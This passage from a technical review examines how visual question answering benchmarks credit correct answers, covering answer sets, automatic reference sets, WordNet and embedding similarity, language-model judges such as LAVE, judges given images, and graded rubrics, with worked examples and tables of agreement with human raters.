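The annotators also judged words in general, rather than as answers to a question about a particular picture. The procedure uses the same set of alternatives wherever a stored answer occurs. The set for "batter" contains "batsman", "hitter", "ballplayer" and "player". If a picture showed a batter, a catcher and a pitcher, and the question was who is on the left, a model could answer "player" without telling them apart. It would still earn at least half credit whenever the reference was "batter".

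The entailment test favours broader terms over more specific ones, because "a batter holds the bat" implies "a player holds the bat" but the reverse doesn't follow. Most false acceptances are therefore true but uninformative. Some could be wrong, though, since the set for "road" includes "paved", which would earn credit for a picture of a dirt road.

The sets are also little help with alternative answers, the largest category in Mañas and colleagues' sample. For example, "balance" doesn't imply "pushing", so no entailment test should accept one in place of the other.

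Luo and colleagues then trained LXMERT on the sets to treat several answers to a question as correct. Its exact-match score on GQA fell from 60.06 to 59.02, while its score with the sets rose from 64.55 to 65.22. The model had probably become more likely to answer "batsman" when the reference was "batter". It is hard to tell whether it also got better at interpreting pictures, because they used the same sets for training and testing.

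### Automatic reference sets for visual dialogue

In *A Revised Generative Evaluation of Visual Dialogue*, Massiceti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020) used a program to pick valid answers from the candidates in VisDial, a dataset of conversations about images with up to ten questions per image. Each question comes with 100 candidate answers, including the reply given in the original conversation. The usual test was to have a model rank the candidates and check how high it placed that reply.

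Many of the other 99 answers were also valid, partly because up to 50 of them were chosen for their similarity to the original, so a model could lose credit for ranking an equally good answer first. A simple program that ignored both the image and the earlier conversation came close to the best models on one of the main ranking measures.

For a small part of the dataset, four or five people marked which of the 100 candidates were valid. For 20.69% of the questions in the validation portion, none of them accepted the original answer. Massiceti and colleagues estimated that paying ten workers five cents each per question to do this for the whole dataset would cost over $500,000.

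They used the existing human labels to train a statistical model that represents questions and answers as lists of numbers and places answers close to the questions they fit. For each new question, the program measured how strongly each candidate answer correlated with the original answer and kept those within one standard deviation of the highest correlation.

| | Human sets | Automatic sets |
|---|---|---|
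| Average number of answers | 12.77 | 7.17 |
| Share of the automatic set that is also in the human set (precision) | | 62.48% |
| Share of the human set that the program found (recall) | | 32.91% |
| Share of answers that new crowd workers kept | 81.48% | 70.66% |

The program missed two thirds of the answers that people had accepted, and more than a third of the answers it chose were not in the human sets. This is a poor result given how lenient the human standard was, with one person's approval enough to include an answer. The better result in the last row may be inflated, because workers in that check had to deselect bad answers, so a worker who did nothing would have approved them all.

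The program's main weakness is probably that it never uses the image. "White" and "black" both fit the question "What color is the remote?", so a method that learns which answers suit which questions will tend to place them close together, even though at most one of them describes a remote of a single colour.

Massiceti and colleagues used the sets to score answers that models wrote, by comparing each answer with the answers in the set for wording and meaning. RVA, which had led the more advanced models on every ranking measure, fell behind an older model on most of the new measures. The human sets gave much the same result on the smaller sample. The change can't be attributed to the additional references alone, because the models were now writing answers instead of ranking them.

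Training on the automatic sets had a similar effect to training on Luo and colleagues' sets. The simple program put the original answer first for 10.73% of questions, down from 16.18%, but it scored better at ranking all the valid answers near the top (0.402, up from 0.349).

### What newer datasets store

Few recent benchmarks have asked ten people to answer each question. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (November 2026) lists VQA datasets with several human answers, and all of them date from 2015 to 2019. Researchers who need such answers often reuse the old ones. For instance, *One-Shot Calibration via Model Editing* uses 19,186 VQAv2 questions on which the workers really disagreed. It treats the ten answers to each question as votes and tests whether a model's confidence is spread over the answers in the same way.

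Newer datasets with several stored answers differ in what counts as a correct reply. In some, any one of the answers is enough. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (2026) uses questions about species, places and artworks that can have several acceptable answers. If a reply doesn't exactly match any of them, a text-only judge decides whether it means the same as one of them.

Other benchmarks give full credit only if the reply includes all of the answers. *M³-VQA* (2026) has about 13,000 questions that involve several people, places or things. It stores other names for each answer, so it can accept many equivalent answers. The score is the number of correct answers in the reply divided by the number of different answers in the reply and the reference together. If the reference is "Austria and Chile", the reply "Austria" scores 1/2, and "Austria, Chile and Peru" scores 2/3. Unlike containment,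 this rule lowers the score for a wrong guess. It suits questions that ask for a complete list, but it would be unfair for the ski poles question, where "balance" alone is a good answer.

In *AQuA*, Jang and Kim (2026) apply the stricter standard to ambiguous questions. One example is "What is this player doing right now?", asked about a picture of one baseball player running and another fielding. The reference reply mentions both. A program selects pictures with two or three prominent objects, judging prominence by size and distance from the centre. GPT-5 then writes the question and the reply, and a smaller model filters the results. Two crowd workers also had to approve each test item after seeing the picture.

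There are about 900 test questions of this type. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, listed the possible answers for a third of them. A model that only answers "running" doesn't get credit for choosing the right strategy, although its answer can still count as correct under a separate score for factual accuracy. People don't always prefer a list. When Jang and Kim asked three people per question how best to respond, the result agreed with the dataset for 32 of 50 such questions. In some of the other cases, people preferred to ask which object was meant.

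Benchmarks can also store regions of the image. In *VQA Therapy*, Chen and colleagues had already outlined the region supporting each valid answer. In *Looking Beyond the One*, Chen, Zou and colleagues (2026) define a question as ambiguous if several regions each support a different valid answer, so a benchmark can identify an ambiguous question without listing every answer. They found that models usually gave fewer valid answers than the picture supported. This approach works for the cabinets and hood above the cooktop, but not for "balance" and "pushing", which rely on the same pair of poles.

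Other benchmarks instead leave out questions with several answers. *Breaking the Visual Shortcuts in Multimodal Knowledge-Based Visual Question Answering* (2025) removed a valid question about a relative of the mandarin duck. The stored answer was the wood duck, but other species may be just as closely related.

### Cost, coverage and false acceptance

The cost depends mostly on the size of the benchmark. VQA reports about 11 million stored answers in VQAv2, many of them used for training, but a test can be much smaller. *SimpleVQA* (2025), a test of factual knowledge, reports spending about $5,202 to label and check some 2,025 questions. At Massiceti and colleagues' price of five cents per answer, 29 answers to each of those questions would cost about $2,900. The cost would be higher at current wages, but still small compared with the cost of developing a model.

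Some questions also need fewer reference answers than others, since most people agree on, for example, whether a door is white. Gurari and Grauman trained a system to predict which questions people would answer differently and requested extra answers only for those. This typically sped up the collection of diverse answers by at least 20% compared with requesting a fixed number per question.

False acceptance is harder to fix because more workers also make more mistakes. If a single match earns full credit, a wrong answer that 5% of people give has a 40% chance of being among ten references and a 77% chance of being among 29. Requiring workers to agree would also exclude rare valid answers, so someone has to check the collected answers against the picture, as the crowd workers did for *AQuA*.

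A lenient comparison adds to the risk. *SIEVES* (2026), which tests whether models can tell when not to answer, has a judge compare the reply with each reference and stop at the first match, so every reference gives a wrong reply another chance to pass. If the judge wrongly found a match in 2% of these comparisons, and its mistakes were independent, ten references would let through about 18% of wrong replies. Real mistakes probably overlap, so the increase would be smaller.

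Some questions have too many correct answers to list. *How Correct Is Your Answer?* (2026), a study of text-only questions, gives the example "Name three cities in Europe". Even if only 500 cities counted, there would be more than 20 million correct combinations. A benchmark could store the 500 cities and check each name separately, but that works only when the possible answers are known in advance.

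One way around this is to collect the models' replies first and then have people grade them. *Artificial Phantasia* (2025) did this for a task in which people and language models follow instructions to imagine a picture and then name what it shows. The same shapes might be balloons, a bouquet or an ice cream. The researchers pooled 2,030 different answers from people and models, removed unusable ones, and had 376 recruits rate how well the rest described the finished picture. Each recruit rated 30 answers, so each answer received about six ratings. Every usable reply got a grade, including those that nobody would have thought to store. But the next model may give an answer that isn't in the pool, which someone would then have to grade.

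## Can similarity measures or language-model judges recognise a correct answer?

Exact match, ANLS and containment compare strings of characters. Other measures are meant to compare meanings, so that the reply "puppy" can earn credit when the stored answer is "dog". Researchers first used word hierarchies, then models that represent texts as numbers, and now mostly use large language models as judges. These methods can recognise many equivalent answers. Alternative answers are harder to recognise, because the word "balance" doesn't show that "pushing" is also true of a picture.

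### Distance in a word hierarchy

Malinowski and Fritz (2014) introduced an early measure of this kind, WUPS, in *A Multi-World Approach to Question Answering about Real-World Scenes*, for a dataset of 12,468 questions and answers about indoor scenes. The answers are colours, numbers, objects or lists of these. There are 894 object categories, so some barely differ. Malinowski and Fritz mention "carton" and "box", which exact match treats as no more alike than "carton" and "horse".

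WUPS builds on Wu-Palmer similarity, which measures how close two words are in a hierarchy such as WordNet. MetaCPAN, a site with software documentation, gives the formula as

similarity(a, b) = 2 × depth(c) / (depth(a) + depth(b)).

Here c is the most specific category that contains both words, and depth is the level in the hierarchy, counted from 1 at the top. Two identical words score 1.

*Visual question answering* (2025), a survey, lists a similarity of 0.9677 for "dog" and "puppy" and 0.8667 for "dog" and "cat". These values fit a hierarchy that has carnivores, the category shared by dogs and cats, on level 13, "dog" and "cat" on level 15, and "puppy" on level 16. The last row below applies the same levels to two breeds directly under "dog".

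| Words | Shared category | Calculation | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog, puppy | dog | 2 × 15 / (15 + 16) | 0.97 |
| dog, cat | carnivore | 2 × 13 / (15 + 15) | 0.87 |
| Newfoundland, poodle | dog | 2 × 15 / (16 + 16) | 0.94 |

A score of 0.87 is far too high for calling a dog a cat. Malinowski and Fritz found that precise answers needed a similarity of around 0.9, so they multiplied any score below that threshold by 0.1. This lowers the score for "cat" to 0.087 and leaves "puppy" at 0.97, but it also leaves "poodle" at 0.94 when the dog is a Newfoundland. Two words on level d that share a parent category always have a similarity of (d − 1)/d, which is at least 0.9 when d is 10 or more. At these detailed levels, the threshold therefore doesn't penalise an answer that names a neighbouring category, even though it is a different thing.

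To handle lists, WUPS finds the closest reference word for each word in the reply and multiplies these similarities. It then does the same for each word in the reference and keeps the smaller product. Suppose the reference is "knife, fork", the reply is "knife", and the two words have a similarity of 0.8. The reply's only word has a perfect match, so the first product is 1. The closest match for "fork" is "knife", so the second product, and the final score, is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. An extra wrong item in the reply lowers the score in the same way.

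A later guide by the same researchers, *Tutorial on Answering Questions about Images with Deep Learning* (2016), lists several weaknesses. WordNet contains "garbage can" but not "garbage bin". It has several meanings for "chair", one of them a person who leads a meeting, and the scoring program uses whichever meaning gives the highest similarity. "Armchair" and "wardrobe" come out surprisingly close. Scores can also change with the version of the hierarchy, and the best threshold depends on the dataset. (The tutorial and the survey both print the formula without the 2, which would give identical words a score of 0.5.)

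WUPS was a reasonable choice for a dataset of object names, but it is of little use for replies such as "for balancing" or "there is a boat on the street", which have no entry in a hierarchy of words.

### Texts as lists of numbers

An embedding model turns a whole text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings. Most measures compare two embeddings a and b by their cosine similarity:

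cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|).

The numerator multiplies entries in the same position and adds the results, and the denominator corrects for the size of the numbers. The result is 1 if the lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

An invented example shows why such measures score "left" and "right" as similar. Suppose each embedding has two entries, one for how much a word is about position and one for the side it refers to. If "left" is (3, 1) and "right" is (3, −1), their cosine similarity is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8, because the large entries match and only the small ones differ. The entries in real embeddings don't have such clear labels, but the same problem arises because "left" and "right" appear in the same kinds of sentences and share most of their meaning.

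Similarity measures give even less weight to a decisive word when it is part of a sentence. Mañas and colleagues give two examples, "the man on the left" versus "the man on the right" and "there is a dog" versus "there is no dog". They tested two embedding measures on replies that crowd workers had judged. BERTScore, which compares texts piece by piece, had a rank correlation of 31.47 with the human scores. A measure based on Sentence-BERT, which uses one embedding for the whole text, reached 56.61. Ordinary VQA accuracy did better than both, at 60.13. Mañas and colleagues think BERTScore did badly because it was designed for full sentences.

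Ging and colleagues made embeddings more useful by comparing the reply with every possible label, which is feasible in their benchmarks built from labelled images because the number of labels is limited. The reply counts as correct if the true label is the closest. For a picture labelled "cougar", the reply "a mountain lion" had a similarity of 0.792 with "cougar" and 0.682 with "lion", so it passed. Exact match and containment would both have rejected it.

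Choosing the closest answer from a list also gives odd results. "A radio compass" was accepted as "magnetic compass", and "a fossilized leaf" was accepted as "trilobite", an extinct sea animal. The reply "fossil" was rejected for the same trilobite because it was closer to "digital watch". Ging and colleagues suspect this is because Fossil is also a watch brand. The method also needs a complete list of possible answers, which a question like "What are the sticks for?" doesn't have.

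### An embedding model trained for short answers

Ordinary embedding models learn to recognise whether two texts are broadly about the same thing. Two answers to one question nearly always are, so the measure has to pick up a much finer difference. Ji, Si and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Flexible Evaluation for Generative Visual Question Answering*, trained models specifically for this. Each training example contains two texts that should have similar embeddings and one that should be further away. The examples come from four sources:

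- pairs of sentences in which one implies or contradicts the other
- two different answers that workers gave to the same question, with a random answer as the contrast
- an answer and its synonym, with an antonym or a random answer as the contrast
- an answer and a full sentence containing it, with the same sentence about a random answer as the contrast

The synonyms and antonyms mattered most. Without them, the smallest model's agreement with people fell from 56.4 to 40.4. Leaving out the workers' different answers lowered it by only 0.8 points. From those answers, the model could in principle learn that "balance" and "pushing" are both acceptable, but when workers disagreed between "yes" and "no", it would equally learn that those two are alike.

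For the test, Ji and colleagues collected replies from five vision-language models on four datasets and removed those identical to the reference. Three annotators rated, from 0 to 10, how close each remaining reply was in meaning to the reference. The test also includes replies rewritten as sentences, and references with small changes in form. The table shows each measure's rank correlation with the annotators' ratings and its results on standard tests of sentence similarity.

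| Measure | Short answers about images | General sentences |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2, which counts shared words and word pairs | −0.4 | 50.1 |
| METEOR, which also matches word stems and synonyms | 10.7 | 53.4 |
| ChatGPT | 20.3 | 73.7 |
| Voyage-lite-02-instruct, an embedding model | 29.1 | 86.3 |
| Sentence-BERT | 44.2 | 76.8 |
| Ji and colleagues' smallest model | 56.4 | 81.2 |
| Ji and colleagues' largest model | 58.1 | 77.9 |

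Voyage-lite was among the best models at comparing general sentences but did worse than the older Sentence-BERT on short answers. Model size made little difference after training. Ji and colleagues' largest model, with 7 billion parameters, and their smallest, with 125 million, scored less than two points apart.

Ji and colleagues also scored several models' answers to the A-OKVQA dataset. The embedding model BGE gave average scores of 94.9 to LXMERT, an older model with short answers, and 91.0 to mPLUG-Owl, which answered in sentences. The specially trained measure narrowly reversed the order, with 67.9 for LXMERT and 69.1 for mPLUG-Owl. BGE once scored LXMERT's wrong answer "police" higher than a sentence that described a garbage collector. It also gave 83.3 to a version of LXMERT whose training had stopped halfway through its first pass over the data, so a high average from such a measure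 means very little by itself.

The annotators rated how similar each reply was to the reference, not whether it was true of the picture. A measure that matched their ratings perfectly would still give "pushing" a low score if the reference were "balance".

### How closely the measures agree with people

Ging and colleagues compared string rules, similarity measures and language-model judges on the same replies to 1,000 VQAv2 questions. They used the most common of each question's ten answers as the only reference. The replies came from BLIP-2, which averaged 1.6 words per reply, and LLaVA, which averaged 12.6. Three people rated each reply from 1 (completely wrong) to 5 (completely right). The table shows each method's correlation with these human ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

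| Measure | Both models | BLIP-2 | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.525 | 0.837 | 0.000 |
| Containment | 0.906 | 0.917 | 0.894 |
| METEOR | 0.689 | 0.895 | 0.830 |
| BERTScore | 0.223 | 0.357 | −0.081 |
| LLaMA-2, no examples | 0.798 | 0.733 | 0.865 |
| LLaMA-2, five examples | 0.919 | 0.943 | 0.894 |
| GPT-4, no examples | 0.947 | 0.964 | 0.929 |
| GPT-4, ten examples | 0.972 | 0.979 | 0.965 |

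Exact match works fairly well for BLIP-2's short answers, but it marks all of LLaVA's answers wrong, including the good ones. METEOR's scores agree well with human judgments when each model is assessed separately, but much less when the two models' answers are pooled, because METEOR gives higher scores to replies of a certain length.

GPT-4 with ten examples had the highest agreement, and Ging and colleagues judged it about as good as an individual human rater. It does better than containment when the reference is longer than the reply. Asked what a zebra was eating, one worker wrote "dry grass". Against that reference, both string rules scored the reply "grass" 0, while GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 each scored it 0.75.

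The grading cost $3.66 per 1,000 replies at the time, or about $785 for one model's answers to all of the roughly 214,000 validation questions. Ging and colleagues recommend containment for large comparisons because it is free and, by these figures, nearly as good.

However, this was an easy test. Ging and colleagues kept only questions on which at least four of the ten original workers agreed, or nine for yes/no questions. They automatically gave a score of 5 to any reply that matched the reference exactly. The raters saw only text and were told not to imagine the picture, so they and the judges were both comparing a reply with one reference answer. Ji and colleagues removed exact matches and got a correlation of only 0.203 (20.3 on their scale) for ChatGPT. They also used a different model and prompt, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the easier replies.

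### LAVE, a judge that sees several reference answers

Mañas and colleagues gave their judge a harder job. Their human raters had looked at the picture and not at the reference answers, while the judge gets the reference answers and not the picture. The method, LAVE, has five steps:

1. Remove rare reference answers. An answer stays only if it occurs at least a quarter as often as the most common one.
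2. Choose a set of eight worked examples. One set is for yes/no questions and the other for all other questions. Each example has a question, reference answers, a reply, an explanation and a rating.
3. Give a language model a description of the task, the eight examples, and the new question with its reference answers and the reply.
4. Have the language model write a short rationale and then a rating of 1 (incorrect), 2 (ambiguous or incomplete) or 3 (correct).
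5. Convert the rating r into a score of (r − 1)/2, which is 0, 0.5 or 1.

In one worked example, the people in a picture are "sitting" according to the reference answers, and the reply is "they are resting". The reply gets a rating of 2 because people who are sitting are often, but not always, resting. In another example, "fruit" is rejected as an answer to "What type of fruit is in the picture?"

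The first step reduces noise but can also remove valid answers. If seven workers say ski poles are for "balance" and three say "pushing", the threshold is 1.75 votes, so the judge receives both answers. If eight say "balance", one says "pushing" and one says "skating", the threshold rises to two votes and the judge receives only "balance". The filter still helped overall. In tests with Flan-T5, an open language model, removing it lowered the rank correlation with human scores from 66.74 to 64.89.

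In the same tests, the correlation was 59.07 with one worked example instead of eight. Leaving out the rationale lowered the correlation from 67.50 to 58.67 for BLIP-2's answers on VQAv2, which has ten reference answers per question. On Visual Genome, which has one, the judge did slightly better without a rationale. Mañas and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps when the judge has to reconcile conflicting references and adds little when there is only one.

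The next table compares VQA accuracy with LAVE on the full test set of 22,050 replies, with GPT-3.5 as the judge.

| Model | Dataset | VQA accuracy | LAVE with GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | VQAv2 | 71.54 | 74.25 |
| BLIP-2 | Visual Genome | 41.19 | 60.19 |
| BLIP-2 | OK-VQA | 48.65 | 61.47 |
| PromptCap | VQAv2 | 65.82 | 71.99 |
| PromptCap | OK-VQA | 48.24 | 57.39 |
| BLIP trained on Visual Genome | VQAv2 | 84.85 | 83.63 |
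| BLIP trained on Visual Genome | OK-VQA | 70.38 | 69.97 |
| BLIP trained on VQAv2 | Visual Genome | 41.90 | 58.47 |
| BLIP trained on VQAv2 | OK-VQA | 68.84 | 67.57 |
| All | All | 60.13 | 68.91 |

LAVE's biggest gains were on Visual Genome, where each question has only one reference answer. VQA accuracy was slightly better in three cases, all with the older BLIP models on datasets with ten references. BLIP was wrong more often than the other models, and a strict rule like VQA accuracy is better than a judge at rejecting wrong answers. VQA accuracy also agreed better with people on yes/no questions (91.37, compared with 88.40).

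No measure could have reached a correlation of 100, because the human raters often disagreed with each other. VQA accuracy with partial credit for similar spelling reached 63.91, achieving more than 40% of LAVE's improvement without a language model. LAVE scored only slightly higher with the open models Flan-T5 (64.99) and Vicuna (64.05). But partial credit for spelling is risky for counts, since "12" and "13" differ by only one character.

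### Which answers the judge gets wrong

Some of the judge's errors are false acceptances. GPT-3.5 accepted "sink" as an answer to "What is this kind of sink called?" and "refrigerator" as an answer to "What does this device generally do?" Both replies are probably true of the picture, but neither answers the question. The judge seems to have checked only whether the replies fitted the topic.

Yes/no questions cause a similar problem. If the question is "Is the floor made of wood?" and the reply is "tile", the judge may accept it as a sensible way to say no, while people tended to reject it. Mañas and colleagues emphatically told the judge that only "yes" or "no" could be correct, but this helped only slightly. It's debatable whether people were right to reject "tile", since it implies "no" and adds a detail.

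Mañas and colleagues then checked how LAVE scored the 400 replies they had sorted by hand, all of which people had accepted but VQA accuracy had underrated. LAVE was best at giving credit to replies that were wordier than the reference or used a synonym. For example, it accepted "american" for a flag when the references were "usa" and "united states of america". It also accepted "there is a boat on the street" as a description of what was ironic in a photo, because the references mentioned a boat out of water.

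Recovery was weaker for broad questions and for questions with several correct answers, which were the largest category. Flan-T5 generally did better than GPT-3.5 on these, although it was the weaker judge overall. A judge that reads only "balance" and "pushing" cannot distinguish a picture of skaters from one of hikers with poles. It can use general knowledge to accept "skating", which is wrong for the hikers, or be more cautious and reject it, which is wrong for the skaters.

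It is uncertain how often a judge needs to see the image. Mañas and colleagues checked whether they could judge the replies in 100 examples from the reference answers alone. They needed the image for 12 and found it helpful for another 11. They concluded that the references usually contain enough visual information, since the people who wrote them had seen the image. But the image mattered when those people had missed a valid answer, which is when a benchmark withholds credit from correct replies. With one reference per question, judges would probably need the image more often.

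### Replies that list several guesses

A model can also get undeserved credit by listing many possible answers. Ging and colleagues tested an extreme case under containment by answering every VQAv2 question with the 20 most common answers in the training data. This list scored 59.91%, higher than LLaVA's 55.66%.

Only some judges detect such lists. One GQA question asks which vegetables are to the left of a bowl, and the reference is "carrots". LLaVA answered carrots and green beans. Containment and LLaMA-2 both gave this full marks, while GPT-4 gave it 0.25. Ging and colleagues say GPT-4 was right to lower the score because the green beans were wrong. However, GPT-4 did not have the picture, so it could not check whether there were green beans next to the carrots. If there had been, the longer reply would have been better than the reference.

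Clear instructions can at least settle how a judge treats extra material. *MAGIC* (Wu, Seoh and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026), a benchmark of 698 GQA questions that tests reasoning as well as answers, has its judge find the model's final conclusion and compare only that with the reference. This prevents a model from getting credit for an answer that it mentions in its reasoning and then rejects. The judge may overlook minor additions but must reject a conclusion that contains incorrect information or unrelated details. By contrast, none of LAVE's eight general examples includes a reply that lists several guesses.

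A judge strictly instructed to penalise every list would also reject good answers, such as "balance and pushing" for the question about ski poles. A list of ten colours for one shirt is different, because the answers can't all be true. The text is often enough for a judge to tell these cases apart, but for the vegetables it would need the picture.

### What happens when the judge changes

Wu and colleagues graded the replies of 12 vision-language models with three judges: Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B. Each pair of judges gave the same verdict on 94.2% of replies on average. The judges' rankings of the models had correlations of 0.86 to 0.95. All three agreed on the two best and the two worst models, but they ordered some of the models in the middle differently. There was no sign that Qwen graded replies from Qwen-family models more leniently.

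Compared with 698 human labels, Qwen was right in 91.5% of cases, which leaves about 59 disagreements. That is a lot if two models differ by only two or three points, although errors in opposite directions may cancel out. A judge's effect on scores depends on two error rates:

reported score = t × a + (1 − t) × b,

where t is the true share of correct replies, a is the share of correct replies that the judge accepts, and b is the share of wrong replies that it accepts.

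| Model | t | a | b | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 95% | 10% | 78.0% |
| B | 70% | 95% | 10% | 69.5% |
| C | 78% | 95% | 20% | 78.5% |

The numbers are invented. The judge has the same error rates for models A and B, so the gap between them shrinks from 10 to 8.5 points but the order stays the same. Model C is slightly worse than A but scores higher, because the judge accepts more of its wrong replies. That could happen if C lists several guesses. An average agreement rate such as 91.5% can't rule this out, since it doesn't show whether the errors favour one model.

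Scores can also change with the judge's version, as the 2025 comparison of two GPT-4o versions showed. When a paper uses a newer version, some of the progress it reports can therefore come from more lenient grading. Mañas and colleagues named the exact version of GPT-3.5 they used, but that helps later researchers only while the provider still offers it. Anyone can keep a copy of an open judge. If the judge is not open, researchers can save the models' replies and regrade them whenever it changes.

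Even with the same judge, the form of the reference answer can affect a model's score. GQA stores a short answer and a full-sentence answer for each question, and Wu and colleagues scored models against both, using a separate prompt for each. InternVL 3 got 49.4% against the full sentences and 56.5% against the short answers. InternVL 2.5, a model of similar size, got 49.9% and 50.0%, so it scored 0.5 points higher than InternVL 3 against the full sentences but 6.5 points lower against the short answers.

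### Judges that see the image

A judge that is given the picture could in principle confirm that "skating" or "green beans" is right. But it would have to perceive the picture correctly, which is the ability the benchmark tests. If the judge and the model being tested make the same mistake, the judge will accept a wrong answer.

In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) tested four large models as judges: Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B. They took 600 questions and tasks about images from existing benchmarks and had Gemini write a good answer to each. Gemini then made altered versions of these answers with specific errors, such as a labrador in place of a dalmatian or a book on top of a table instead of under it. People checked every altered answer and labelled harmless changes, such as paraphrases, as ones that should not affect the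 score.

The table gives the lowest and highest results among the four judges with the simplest prompts. An ideal judge would have 0% in the middle column and 100% in the last one.

| Method | Errors that didn't affect the verdict | Harmless changes that didn't affect the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Score one answer, without a reference | 32.3–44.1% | 43.1–50.0% |
| Score one answer, with the original answer as the reference | 15.1–21.8% | 17.3–26.1% |
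| Choose the better of two answers | 13.1–22.8% | 12.8–18.3% |

Without a reference, the judges gave the same score to the good answer and the faulty one in about a third or more of cases, even though they were given the image. Asking for separate scores on several named aspects reduced that share to between 24.6% and 33.3%. More time for reasoning didn't help consistently.

With a reference, the judges caught more errors but were also less willing to accept valid differences. The best judge gave full marks to 15.1% of the faulty answers and 17.3% of the harmless variants, so by this measure it hardly distinguished between them. These figures may understate its ability, because it could have taken off one point for a paraphrase and several for an error, and the table counts both as a change. The harmless variants were also failed attempts to plant an error, so they may have been closer to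 errors than ordinary paraphrases are.

Results with and without a reference are not perfectly comparable. Without a reference, an error counts as missed if the faulty answer gets the same score as the original, but with a reference, it counts as missed only if the faulty answer gets full marks. A judge that rarely gives full marks would therefore appear to miss fewer errors when it has a reference.

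Khan and colleagues also replaced the reference with a differently worded correct answer. Gemini then missed 18.8% of errors, up from 15.1%, and Qwen missed 23.1%, up from 21.8%. Part of the judges' earlier success had come from comparing the wording of two nearly identical texts. The higher figures are probably more realistic, because a model's reply in a real benchmark is seldom a copy of the reference with one detail changed.

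Judges found errors most reliably when choosing between two answers, but this method makes them prefer one even when both are equally good. It also ranks answers instead of measuring the percentage that are correct, so it can't directly replace the usual score.

Some of the planted "errors" would be acceptable in many VQA benchmarks. Khan and colleagues count it as an error to write that a woman is in a vehicle when the original says she is in a Tesla, or to leave out that a hat is red and striped. Whether such a reply deserves credit depends on how much detail the question requires, so a judge that accepts "vehicle" for "What is the woman in?" hasn't necessarily overlooked anything.

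These results show that judges given the image still miss many visual errors. Khan and colleagues didn't test the same judges without the image, so the results don't show whether having it helps. Mañas and colleagues added a human-written description of the image to LAVE's prompt. The correlation with human scores rose only from 66.74 to 66.94 overall, though it improved by about two points for BLIP-2's replies on Visual Genome. A general description often won't mention the detail that a question is about, so this is weak evidence against showing the judge the image itself.

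Zhang's benchmark of long documents uses a text-only judge, while *VisualNeedle* shows its judge the image but tries exact match first. Because of that order, a judge that misreads the image can't reject a reply that repeats the stored answer, though it can still accept a wrong reply that looks plausible. To test whether the image is worth including, researchers could give one judge the same replies with and without it, and have people who see the image label which replies are valid alternatives.

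## Do graded rubrics credit partial and alternative answers fairly?

A rubric describes what a correct reply must contain, which alternatives or ranges are acceptable, and what makes a reply wrong, whereas a list of reference answers gives examples of correct replies. A rubric can also set how much credit an incomplete reply gets. For the question about the ski poles, a rubric could accept anything skiers use their poles for, which would cover "skating" even if nobody had thought of that answer.

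Suppose a picture shows a man repairing a bicycle while a girl next to him eats an ice cream. The question is "What is happening here?", and the only reference answer is "a man is repairing a bicycle". An invented rubric for this question might read:

- 5 points: the reply mentions the repair or the girl eating ice cream
- 3 points: the reply mentions the man and the bicycle, but not the repair
- 0 points: the reply describes something that isn't happening, such as someone riding the bicycle

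| Reply | Exact match | Judge with one reference | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man is fixing a bike | 0 | 1 | 5 of 5 |
| A man is kneeling by a bicycle | 0 | 0.5 | 3 of 5 |
| A girl is eating ice cream | 0 | 0 | 5 of 5 |
| A man is riding a bicycle | 0 | 0 | 0 of 5 |
| Average | 0% | 38% | 65% |

The middle column shows how a text-only judge with a three-point scale like LAVE's would score the answers. It would give no credit for the girl because the reference doesn't mention her. The rubric gives credit for her because its author saw her in the picture and included her. A judge using the rubric doesn't need the picture either, since the author has already confirmed the alternative answer.

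This works only for alternatives the rubric's author thought of. If a dog in the background is running off with the man's glove, "A dog is stealing a glove" is also true, but this rubric doesn't cover it.

### Experts who can overrule the reference

An earlier way to give partial credit was to let experts decide case by case. *Fully Authentic Visual Question Answering Dataset from Online Communities* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents VQAonline, a dataset of 64,696 questions with pictures from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The reference answer for each question is the one the asker accepted. These answers average 173 words, so a model will almost never match one exactly.

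Ten experts in fields such as law, botany and music each rated six models' replies to 20 questions, for a total of 1,200 ratings. They gave a reply 0 if it was wrong, 0.5 if it was partly right and 1 if it was right. They could also give credit to a reply that wasn't in the reference if it made sense to them.

Chen, Liu and colleagues then compared each model's average rating with its average score on six automatic measures.

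| Measure | What it compares with the reply | Correlation with experts |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 as a judge | the reference | 0.975 |
| METEOR | words in the reference, including stems and synonyms | 0.971 |
| BERTScore | embeddings of the reference | 0.900 |
| RefCLIP-S | embeddings of the image and the reference | 0.892 |
| ROUGE-L | the longest sequence of words shared with the reference | 0.874 |
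| CLIP-S | an embedding of the image | 0.662 |

Each correlation is calculated from only six pairs of averages, one pair per model. A high value means that the measure separates good models from bad ones much as the experts do, but not that it grades individual replies well or gives the right amount of credit. On a larger sample of about 2,000 questions, LLaMA-2 gave BLIP-2 an average of 0.53 and mPLUG-Owl 0.62. The experts had given them 0.10 and 0.57 on their 200 questions. LLaMA-2 put the two models in the same order as the experts, but it gave about half credit to BLIP-2, whose replies the experts had mostly rejected.

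### How three benchmarks write and apply rubrics

Three benchmarks from 2026 are designed to settle such decisions in advance. *Towards Multimodal Lifelong Understanding* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes MM-Lifelong, which has a rubric for each of 1,289 questions about long recordings, including livestreams from a 51-day period. People first listed the required facts, valid alternatives, acceptable ranges for numbers and times, and conditions that make a reply wrong. The model GPT-5.6-sol then checked the list against the video evidence and looked at sample replies from various systems. It could add other wordings if the evidence supported them, and it defined what each score from 0 to 5 meant for that question.

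The researchers froze the rubrics before they scored any system. Another model, GPT-5.6-luna, grades each reply without seeing the video. The final result is the share of available points,

score = 100 × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / (5N),

where N is the number of questions and each s is the score for one reply.

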